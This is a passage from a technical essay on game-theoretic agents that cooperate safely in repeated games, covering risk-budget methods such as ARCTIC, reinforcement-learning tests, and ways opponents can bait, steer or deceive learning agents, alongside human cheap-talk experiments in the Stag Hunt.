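The first term is the value of the first I rounds, and the second credits the agent for partial cooperation during those rounds. If I exceeds T, the agent never reaches full cooperation, and T replaces I.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, d is 3/4, so C is 3 and Φ is about 2.3. A budget of 0.01 gives a delay of six rounds, and a budget of 0.001 gives nine. Six rounds are most of a ten-round match but 0.6% of a 1,000-round match. Roman and colleagues conclude that giving up a little safety leads to almost optimal cooperation in the long run.

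The exact numbers are less reliable than the conclusion that the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The assumed limit on payoffs leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating in the current round. When the table includes this loss, a small budget triples every two rounds, which is a factor of 1.73 per round instead of 2.3. The proof also starts the probability of cooperation at ε, although a budget of ε would allow 4ε. These two errors partly cancel out, and neither changes the conclusion.

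Biologists and economists had already studied cooperation that starts small. *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment* (Roberts and Sherratt, 1998) considered partners who build up cooperation by investing more over time. A later experiment, *The development of cooperative relationships*, tested a "raising-the-stakes" strategy, which invests very little at first and then more if the partner matches it. Participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. Participants gave more as the rounds went on and tended to match changes in what their partner gave.

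Starting small may not be enough when the stakes become high. *One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a study by Andreoni and Samuelson in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma twice, with a fixed total stake divided between the two rounds. Putting the larger stake in the second round was best, but players cooperated little in a round with a high stake. In the second round, they had no later reward to protect. ARCTIC's condition likewise makes the agent defect in the last round, because the sum on the right is 0 when no rounds are left.

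### Why two copies are slow to trust each other

Roman and colleagues first tested ARCTIC in matches of 100 rounds, with 5% random noise in the players' moves and a discount factor of 0.9. They averaged the results over 200 runs. The partners were Tit-for-Tat, an agent that fully held the cooperative belief, a copy of ARCTIC and an adversary that always defected.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC soon cooperated at rate x with Tit-for-Tat and with the agent that held the cooperative belief. It rarely cooperated with the adversary. Its budget grew much more slowly when it played a copy of itself. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs used in the previous section, it learned to cooperate with every partner except the adversary. It cooperated fully by the end if x and the probability it assigned to the partner cooperating in the current round were both high enough.

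Roman and colleagues explain that two copies of ARCTIC are slow to cooperate because both are cautious. More precisely, both start with a budget of 0, so neither can risk cooperating first. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round, which gives a defecting agent 3/4 of a point to risk. Two copies of ARCTIC would defect forever if noise did not occasionally make one of them cooperate by accident.

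Once both agents have a budget to risk, trust can grow quickly. If two agents with budgets of ε each cooperate with probability 4ε, each gains 3ε from the other's cooperation and loses ε from its own, so both budgets triple in every round. Starting from 0.001, two agents that used their whole budgets this way would always cooperate from round 7. ARCTIC can't use such a small budget, because it doesn't cooperate until it can do so with probability x.

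### Tests with reinforcement learning

Roman and colleagues also trained neural networks to play both games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from its payoffs. To give an agent the cooperative belief, they trained it in an environment where the belief was true. Whenever the agent had cooperated enough, its partner received the agent's payoff as well as the partner's own. The ARCTIC agents also received their current budget as an input. After training, all the agents played the ordinary game.

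The table shows ARCTIC's average total over 100 rounds when it started with a budget of 0 or 1. Mutual defection is worth 25 in both games. Mutual cooperation is worth 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt.

| Partner | Prisoner's Dilemma, budget 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma, budget 1 | Stag Hunt, budget 0 | Stag Hunt, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of ARCTIC | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
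| Agent with the cooperative belief | 57.84 | 56.23 | 93.52 | 94.56 |
| Ordinary learner | 24.83 | 24.65 | 94.31 | 95.19 |
| Adversary | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |

ARCTIC stayed close to its safety value against the adversary. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent with the cooperative belief but no budget earned only 9.89 against the same adversary, which earned 70.34.

The starting budget mattered a lot when copies played each other. In the Stag Hunt, raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the score against the adversary by 0.25 points and raised the score with a copy by 46.34. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loss was 0.18 and the gain was 11.23. The score of 45.35 in that game is close to the 50 that two agents can expect when each cooperates half the time, which is the relevant comparison because Roman and colleagues set x to 0.5.

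Ganguly and colleagues measure cooperation by the share of the possible joint gain over maximin play that the players achieve. Two copies of ARCTIC that started with no budget achieved 18% of this gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3% in the Stag Hunt. With a starting budget of 1, they achieved 41% and 64%.

Ordinary learners cooperate in this Stag Hunt without help. They earned 99.53 with their own copies but only 0.13 against the adversary. Whether ARCTIC's protection is worthwhile therefore depends on the likely partner. Suppose each type of agent will meet either a copy of itself or the adversary. The ordinary learner earns more on average than ARCTIC with no starting budget if the chance of meeting a copy is above 25%. If ARCTIC starts with a budget of 1, the chance must be above 48%.

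### What ARCTIC takes for granted

ARCTIC never checks whether its partner rewards cooperation. The budget records how well the agent has done, but not why. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who always cooperates fills the budget, so ARCTIC cooperates too, though it would earn more by defecting. If the partner requires a higher rate of cooperation than x, ARCTIC cannot detect this. Roman and colleagues point out that when several styles of cooperation are successful, designers would have to agree on one or build agents that can adapt.

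The guarantee also does not ensure a fair division of the gains. If the agent always cooperates, an opponent can keep the agent's budget from shrinking on average by cooperating slightly more than a third of the time. The agent then earns little more than its safety value of 1/4, while the opponent earns about 11/12. Roman and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exploitation and leave it to future work. They also did not test the opponent discussed in the next section, which cooperates only to enlarge the budget and then defects.

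In both test games, each player has two moves, one of them obviously cooperative. In a larger game, the agent would have to estimate its safety value and work out which sequences of moves count as cooperation. If its estimate were too high, it would build up a budget too slowly. If the estimate were too low, it would count winnings it had not made and risk them.

### Learning how the partner responds

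In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) replace the assumed response with a learned one. Their agent trains a model on its partner's moves to predict how the partner will respond to each move the agent might make. It doesn't see the partner's payoffs, so it estimates them from what it would receive in the partner's position. It learns one strategy with the partner's estimated payoff added to its own and another with that estimate subtracted.

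The agent begins with the first, cooperative strategy and keeps a running total of how much worse the partner's moves are for it than a cooperative partner's would be. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the second strategy for a fixed number of rounds, then resets the total and cooperates again.

Morri and colleagues tested the method against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a version that always used the cooperative strategy earned 0.7 a round, less than its safety value of 1, while PPO earned 3.7. With switching, the two players together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were still learning, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. In the Stag Hunt, switching raised the joint payoff from 4 for two PPO learners to almost the maximum of 8.

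Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a grid game where players must share the work of cleaning a river so that apples grow. The joint reward was 16 with switching and 18 without, but the results varied enough that the difference may be due to chance. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment is less useful when the main problem is coordination.

This agent cooperates first and records outcomes that are worse than it expected, whereas ARCTIC waits until it has earned enough budget to cooperate. Cooperating first avoids the deadlock between two copies that both start with no budget. But Morri and colleagues prove no lower bound on the agent's payoff, and an opponent that always defects can take a little more each time the agent returns to cooperation, so the total loss keeps growing with the length of the match. ARCTIC's budget stays at 0 against such an opponent.

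Another approach removes the risk of cooperating, so the agent needs no budget for it. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) let each player choose a move and decide whether to let a mediator change it. If both players delegate, the mediator picks the outcome with the highest total payoff among those that leave neither player worse off than their chosen moves would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who choose to defect but delegate therefore get the payoff for mutual cooperation. If only one delegates, the mediator changes nothing.

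In a two-player game, delegating to a mediator cannot lower a player's payoff if the mediator knows what both players want. McAleer and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learners in Cleanup, a similar river-cleaning game, and the learners came to delegate every time. But the method needs a mediator that both players allow to act for them, while an agent using ARCTIC can protect itself without the opponent's consent.

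## When an opponent gains from being mispredicted

Damer and Gini claim that opponents have less reason to deceive in more cooperative games. They base this on reasoning about payoffs, since they published no results for their example, Battle of the Sexes. The reasoning works for that game, but not for every game in which the players share interests.

### Which opponents want to mislead the agent

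Suppose the opponent has chosen a move, and the agent will play a best response to whatever move it predicts. The opponent has a motive to deceive if it earns more when the agent predicts a different move. The table compares the opponent's earnings under correct and wrong predictions in five games, with the same payoffs as before. In the first two games, the agent wrongly predicts Rock. In the other three, the opponent has only two moves, so the agent wrongly predicts the one the opponent didn't choose.

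| Game | Opponent's actual move | Opponent's payoff if the prediction is right | Opponent's payoff if the prediction is wrong | Agent's loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Scissors | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rock/Spock/Paper/Lizard/Scissors | Paper | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chicken | Swerve | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | Straight | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Stag Hunt | Hare | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
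| Stag Hunt | Stag | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Battle of the Sexes | A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Battle of the Sexes | B | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, as in any zero-sum game, the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses. The players of the five-move game share some interests, but the opponent's motive to deceive is just as strong. In Battle of the Sexes, a wrong prediction leaves both players with nothing, so an opponent who plans to vote for B wants the agent to know it.

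In Battle of the Sexes, the opponent can still gain from the agent's predictions by insisting on its favourite. Suppose the agent uses fictitious play and starts as if the opponent had already voted once for each candidate. The agent votes for A until it thinks the opponent's chance of voting for A is below 1/3. If the opponent votes for B every time, the agent switches to B in the third round. The opponent misses the 1 point it could have had by agreeing on A in each of the first two rounds, but then gets 2 points a round instead of 1, so its total is higher from round 5 onwards.

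This is commitment rather than deception, because the agent ends up predicting the opponent correctly. A better prediction method would only make the agent give in sooner. A risk budget doesn't help either, because the agent's payoff of 1 per round is above its safety value of 2/3.

In Chicken, commitment and deception are hard to tell apart. A driver who will go straight and a driver who will swerve both want the agent to expect them to go straight, because the agent may then swerve.

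### Aumann's argument about promises

The Stag Hunt is a more serious problem for Damer and Gini's claim. Even a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts stag, earning 3/4 instead of 1/4. Both kinds of hunter therefore have a reason to promise to hunt stag.

Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a similar game, in which hunting stag together gives each player 9 and hunting it alone gives 0. Hunting hare gives 8 if the other player hunts stag and 7 if both hunt hare. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". In Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, a player wants to announce a vote for B only if it will vote for B.

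Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that promises would work anyway. A player who expects the other to believe its promise to hunt stag does best to keep that promise, since hunting stag then yields 9 and hunting hare yields 8. Only a player who intends to hunt hare regardless gains from lying. Farrell had also suggested that the order of decisions might matter. Aumann's argument is convincing if players choose their move before their message, but less so if they choose the message first.

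### Testing the argument on people

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared two versions of the Stag Hunt with 160 participants in Manchester. In both, players earned 1,000 points each if they hunted stag together, and a player who hunted stag alone earned nothing. In the first version, a hare hunter always earned 800, so had no reason to care what the other player did. In the second, a hare hunter earned 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if both hunted hare, which gave hare hunters a reason to lie.

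In some sessions, both players announced their intentions at the same time before choosing. Each session had ten rounds, with a new partner in every round. The last row of the table shows the average payoff, calculated from the frequencies that Clark and colleagues report.

| Result | No reason to lie: no messages | No reason to lie: messages | Reason to lie: no messages | Reason to lie: messages |
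|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2% | 70% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Only one hunts stag | 30% | 13.5% | 27% | 47% |
| Both hunt hare | 68% | 16.5% | 67.5% | 34.5% |
| Average payoff | 684 | 886 | 649 | 638 |

Messages made stag hunting more common in both versions, but they raised the average payoff only in the first. In the second, they led many people to hunt stag when the other player did not. Participants who announced that they would hunt stag did so 87% of the time in the first version and 45% in the second. Even when both players had announced stag, fewer than half the choices in the second version were stag. Hunting stag in that version is worthwhile only if a player is more than 7/8 sure that the other will do the same, so it was sensible to distrust the announcements. The results support Aumann, according to the published version of the study (2001).

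Charness reached a different conclusion from experiments with 252 participants in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a slip of paper. Charness used three versions of the Stag Hunt, in all of which the sender had a reason to lie, and a Prisoner's Dilemma for comparison. In one set of Stag Hunt sessions, senders chose their move before writing the message, and receivers knew this.

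| Game and order of decisions | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that were true | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, message first | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, move first | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Stag Hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the first three rows, "Cooperate" means hunting stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants were quite willing to break a written promise when they gained from it. In the Stag Hunt, they mostly kept their promises if they made them before choosing a move. When they chose a move first and then made the promise, two of the six groups nearly always hunted stag, two soon settled on hare, and two were still divided after ten rounds.

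The payoffs do not explain why the two studies disagree. When Charness repeated the experiment with Clark and colleagues' payoffs, both players hunted stag 84% of the time. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust a written message more than a computer message, or that the two groups of participants had different expectations. A promise can therefore be useful even when the player making it has a reason to lie, but an agent needs to know how often such promises are true before it relies on one.

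An agent in a repeated game can also watch what its opponent does. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with information about the other player's previous move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Messages had more effect than observed moves in games where players had a reason to believe the messages, and less effect in games where they didn't.

Moves are harder to fake than promises because a misleading move affects the opponent's own payoff. In the Stag Hunt, an opponent who hunts stag to win the agent's trust and then switches to hare gets 3/4 instead of 1, so it would do better to keep hunting stag. Damer and Gini's claim is therefore more convincing for this game when the agent relies on moves rather than promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who switches to defecting against a cooperator gains immediately, getting 1 instead of 3/4.

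### Losing on purpose to raise the agent's budget

Safe Policy Selection lets the agent risk more after it has done well. A patient opponent could try to exploit this by losing on purpose until the agent's risk budget is large, then starting to win while the agent is taking large risks.

Suppose an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors can work out the agent's strategy in each round. For the first ten rounds, the opponent plays the move that the agent predicts. The agent wins a point each time, and its budget rises from 1 to about 13. From round 11, the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. The agent's budget allows a full bet on its wrong prediction in each of the next 13 rounds, and it loses them all. The table compares the agent's total expected payoff with what it would get if the opponent attacked from the start.

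| After round | Opponent loses ten rounds on purpose | Opponent attacks from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −2.93 |
| 23 | −3 | −3.73 |
| 24 | −3.78 | −3.78 |
| 100 | −5.19 | −5.19 |
| 1,000 | −7.49 | −7.49 |

The opponent gains nothing from the bait, because by round 24 it has only won back the points it gave away.

In every zero-sum game, the opponent's total gain above the value of the game equals the agent's total shortfall, and the budget rule limits both to the sum of McCracken and Bowling's allowances. This limit holds however the opponent divides its wins and losses between rounds.

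The limit on the agent's losses applies to the whole match, so the agent can lose more than that in a later part of it. Between rounds 11 and 23, it loses 13 points, far more than the 7.49 it could lose over a full match of 1,000 rounds. Damer and Gini's opponent that switched strategy after 50 rounds similarly took advantage of a large budget, though without planning to. An opponent can benefit from losing on purpose at the start if only the later rounds count or the stakes rise during the match.

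Outside zero-sum games, the limit on the agent's shortfall doesn't limit what the opponent earns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, take an agent that cooperates as much as its budget allows and may only risk what it has won, like the agent used to illustrate ARCTIC. With a budget of at least 1/4, it always cooperates. The opponent can repeat a cycle of three rounds:

| Agent's budget | Opponent's move | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Next budget |
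|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Defect | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Defect | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The opponent averages 11/12 a round, while the agent gets exactly its safety value of 1/4, so the guarantee holds. Compared with steady cooperation, the opponent gains 1/6 and the agent loses 1/2 on average in each round of the cycle.

ARCTIC's cap on the budget limits the damage from a single betrayal, but it doesn't stop the cycle, because the cycle can continue without the budget ever going above 3/4. To stop the cycle, the agent would have to compare its results with what it could earn from a cooperative partner instead of with its safety value.

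### Steering a learner

An opponent can also use the agent's learning rule to lead it towards particular moves, as Munoz de Cote and Jennings did with fictitious play. Their method defeats an agent that simply best-responds to a tally of its opponent's past moves, but in a zero-sum game, Safe Policy Selection would still limit the agent's losses.

A no-regret learner seems better protected, since in the long run it does at least as well as if it had played any single move throughout. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what an opponent can earn against such a learner with the Stackelberg payoff, which the opponent would get by committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond. Under mild assumptions, the opponent can always guarantee itself at least the Stackelberg payoff, and it can't get more if the learner has only two moves.

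With three or more moves, the result depends on how the agent learns. A mean-based learner, such as Hedge, nearly always plays moves that would have done well, on average, against all the opponent's past moves. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg payoff against such a learner, because old rounds still influence the learner after the opponent changes strategy.

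*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the opponent plays Up for the first half of the match and Down for the second. A game with the following payoffs, with the agent's listed first, works the same way.

| Opponent plays | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Mid | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

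The opponent wants to play Down while the agent plays Right. But if the opponent committed to Down, the agent would play Mid. To make Right a best response, the opponent would have to play Up at least half the time, which would reduce its average payoff to 0 or less. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

Now suppose the match has 1,000 rounds and the agent always plays whichever move would have earned the most so far.

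| Rounds | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Agent's total for these rounds | Opponent's total for these rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | −50 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 0 | 900 |

During the last 450 rounds, Mid would earn the agent 1 point a round. The agent doesn't play it because it still counts the 500 points Mid would have lost in the first half. A real mean-based learner would change moves more gradually, but the effect would be similar.

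The agent finishes with a total of 0, which equals both its safety value and the most it could have earned by playing one move throughout the match. It therefore has no shortfall and no regret, and Safe Policy Selection would have allowed every move it made. But the opponent averages 0.9 a round instead of 0, and an agent that played Left in the first half and Mid in the second would have earned 550.

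A no-swap-regret algorithm is a stricter kind of learner that avoids this trap. For each move, it checks whether another move would have done better in the rounds where it played that move. Here the check would show that Mid would have beaten Right in every round where the learner played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg payoff against such a learner.

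In the settings that Deng and colleagues and others studied, the opponent's advantage comes from knowing the agent's payoffs. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) proves that an opponent who also has private information can eventually take the whole surplus from any no-regret learner, including the no-swap-regret algorithms that earlier work had called non-manipulable.

A third player can also manipulate two such learners together. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), each learner wants to match the third player's move, while the third player wants the two learners to choose differently. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same moves, so they always have the same mixed strategy, but they draw their moves independently. If the third player keeps that strategy evenly split between two moves, the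 learners choose differently half the time, and neither learner's own guarantee prevents this.

Steering requires the opponent to know the agent's learning rule and plan many rounds ahead, which can take a lot of computation. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) study this obstacle. But the opponent can profit without the best possible plan, as the simple switch from Up to Down shows.

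The agent may not do well even when the opponent can't exceed its Stackelberg payoff. In Battle of the Sexes, the opponent's Stackelberg payoff is 2, which leaves the agent with 1. But in the Stag Hunt, the opponent does best by committing to stag, which gives both players the game's highest payoff. If the agent learns from the opponent's moves, the opponent can also steer it into cooperation.

### Imitating another kind of player

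Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety requires the agent to know the opponent's payoffs. An agent that doesn't know them could try to learn them from the opponent's replies. This gives the opponent a reason to reply as if it had different payoffs.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who imitate a different type of player to mislead the leader. A follower can benefit significantly by getting the leader to choose a strategy far from the leader's best. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers a leader who knows its own payoffs but has to learn the follower's, and treats the follower's choice of a false identity as an optimisation problem.

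In Battle of the Sexes, the opponent could pretend that agreeing on A is worth nothing to it. An agent acting as leader would then conclude that only agreement on B is possible, and would vote for B. The agent would predict the opponent's vote correctly but be wrong about its payoffs. In this game, the opponent therefore has a reason to hide how willing it is to compromise, though it has no reason to hide its next move.

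By pretending to be hostile, an ordinary self-interested opponent could exploit Damer and Gini's idea of offering better terms to a mildly hostile opponent. Suppose one does this in the five-move game, and the agent responds by lowering its probability of playing Spock from 0.6 to 0.58. The opponent then gets 0.34 a round from playing Rock, up from 0.30, and the agent does worse.

Near these probabilities, the opponent gives up very little by keeping up the pretence and playing Paper instead of Rock. A risk budget limits how much the agent can lose when the opponent does this, but it doesn't stop the agent from offering better terms than it needs to.

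A leader can reduce the damage by choosing a policy that accounts for deceit. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* reports that finding the best such policy is computationally intractable, whereas a leader facing honest followers can compute its best strategy in polynomial time.

### False claims of goodwill

An opponent could simply claim to care about the agent's payoff. Damer simulated the effect of such claims in a series of randomly generated games. Each player chose from 16 moves, and the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1. Because the game changed every round, players couldn't learn by repetition which moves were cooperative.

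Damer describes each player's intentions with a number called its attitude. To choose a strategy, the players replace their payoffs with

own payoff + attitude · other player's payoff

and play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. A player with an attitude of 1 values the other's payoff as much as its own. At 0 it is indifferent to the other's payoff, and at −1 it cares only about the difference between the two. Over 1,000 games in which the players knew each other's attitudes, the average payoff rose from 0.80 when both were indifferent to 0.90 when both had an attitude of 1. An attitude of only 0.2 on both sides was enough to reach 0.87.

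When each player wrongly assumed that the other was indifferent to its payoff, they chose strategies that worked badly together. Damer therefore considered letting players announce their attitudes, and simulated an indifferent player who lied to one who believed it. The liar gained most by claiming an attitude of 1, which means valuing the other player's payoff as much as its own.

Believing the opponent's claim nearly always lowered the believer's payoff. Damer found one exception, when the believer was hostile. In that case, an indifferent opponent could sometimes do better by claiming to be hostile and then playing something else, because the believer no longer gave up some of its own payoff to harm the opponent. Damer presents the results as graphs, without exact figures.

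Damer's solution is to ignore announcements and estimate the opponent's attitude from its moves. The agent starts with 400 guesses about the opponent's attitude, what the opponent believes about the agent's attitude, and how the opponent chooses between equilibria. After each round, the agent gives more weight to the guesses under which the observed move was likely. It then adopts an attitude slightly higher than its estimate of the opponent's, up to a maximum of 1. Two such agents, each aiming 0.1 above the other, gradually reach full cooperation.

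The agent risks little by being slightly more generous than its opponent, but Damer points out that the opponent can still exploit this. It can ignore the agent's generosity and do slightly better than it would against an indifferent player. It can also look for moves that seem cooperative but serve its own interests, or that seem very generous but barely lower its own payoff in that round's game.
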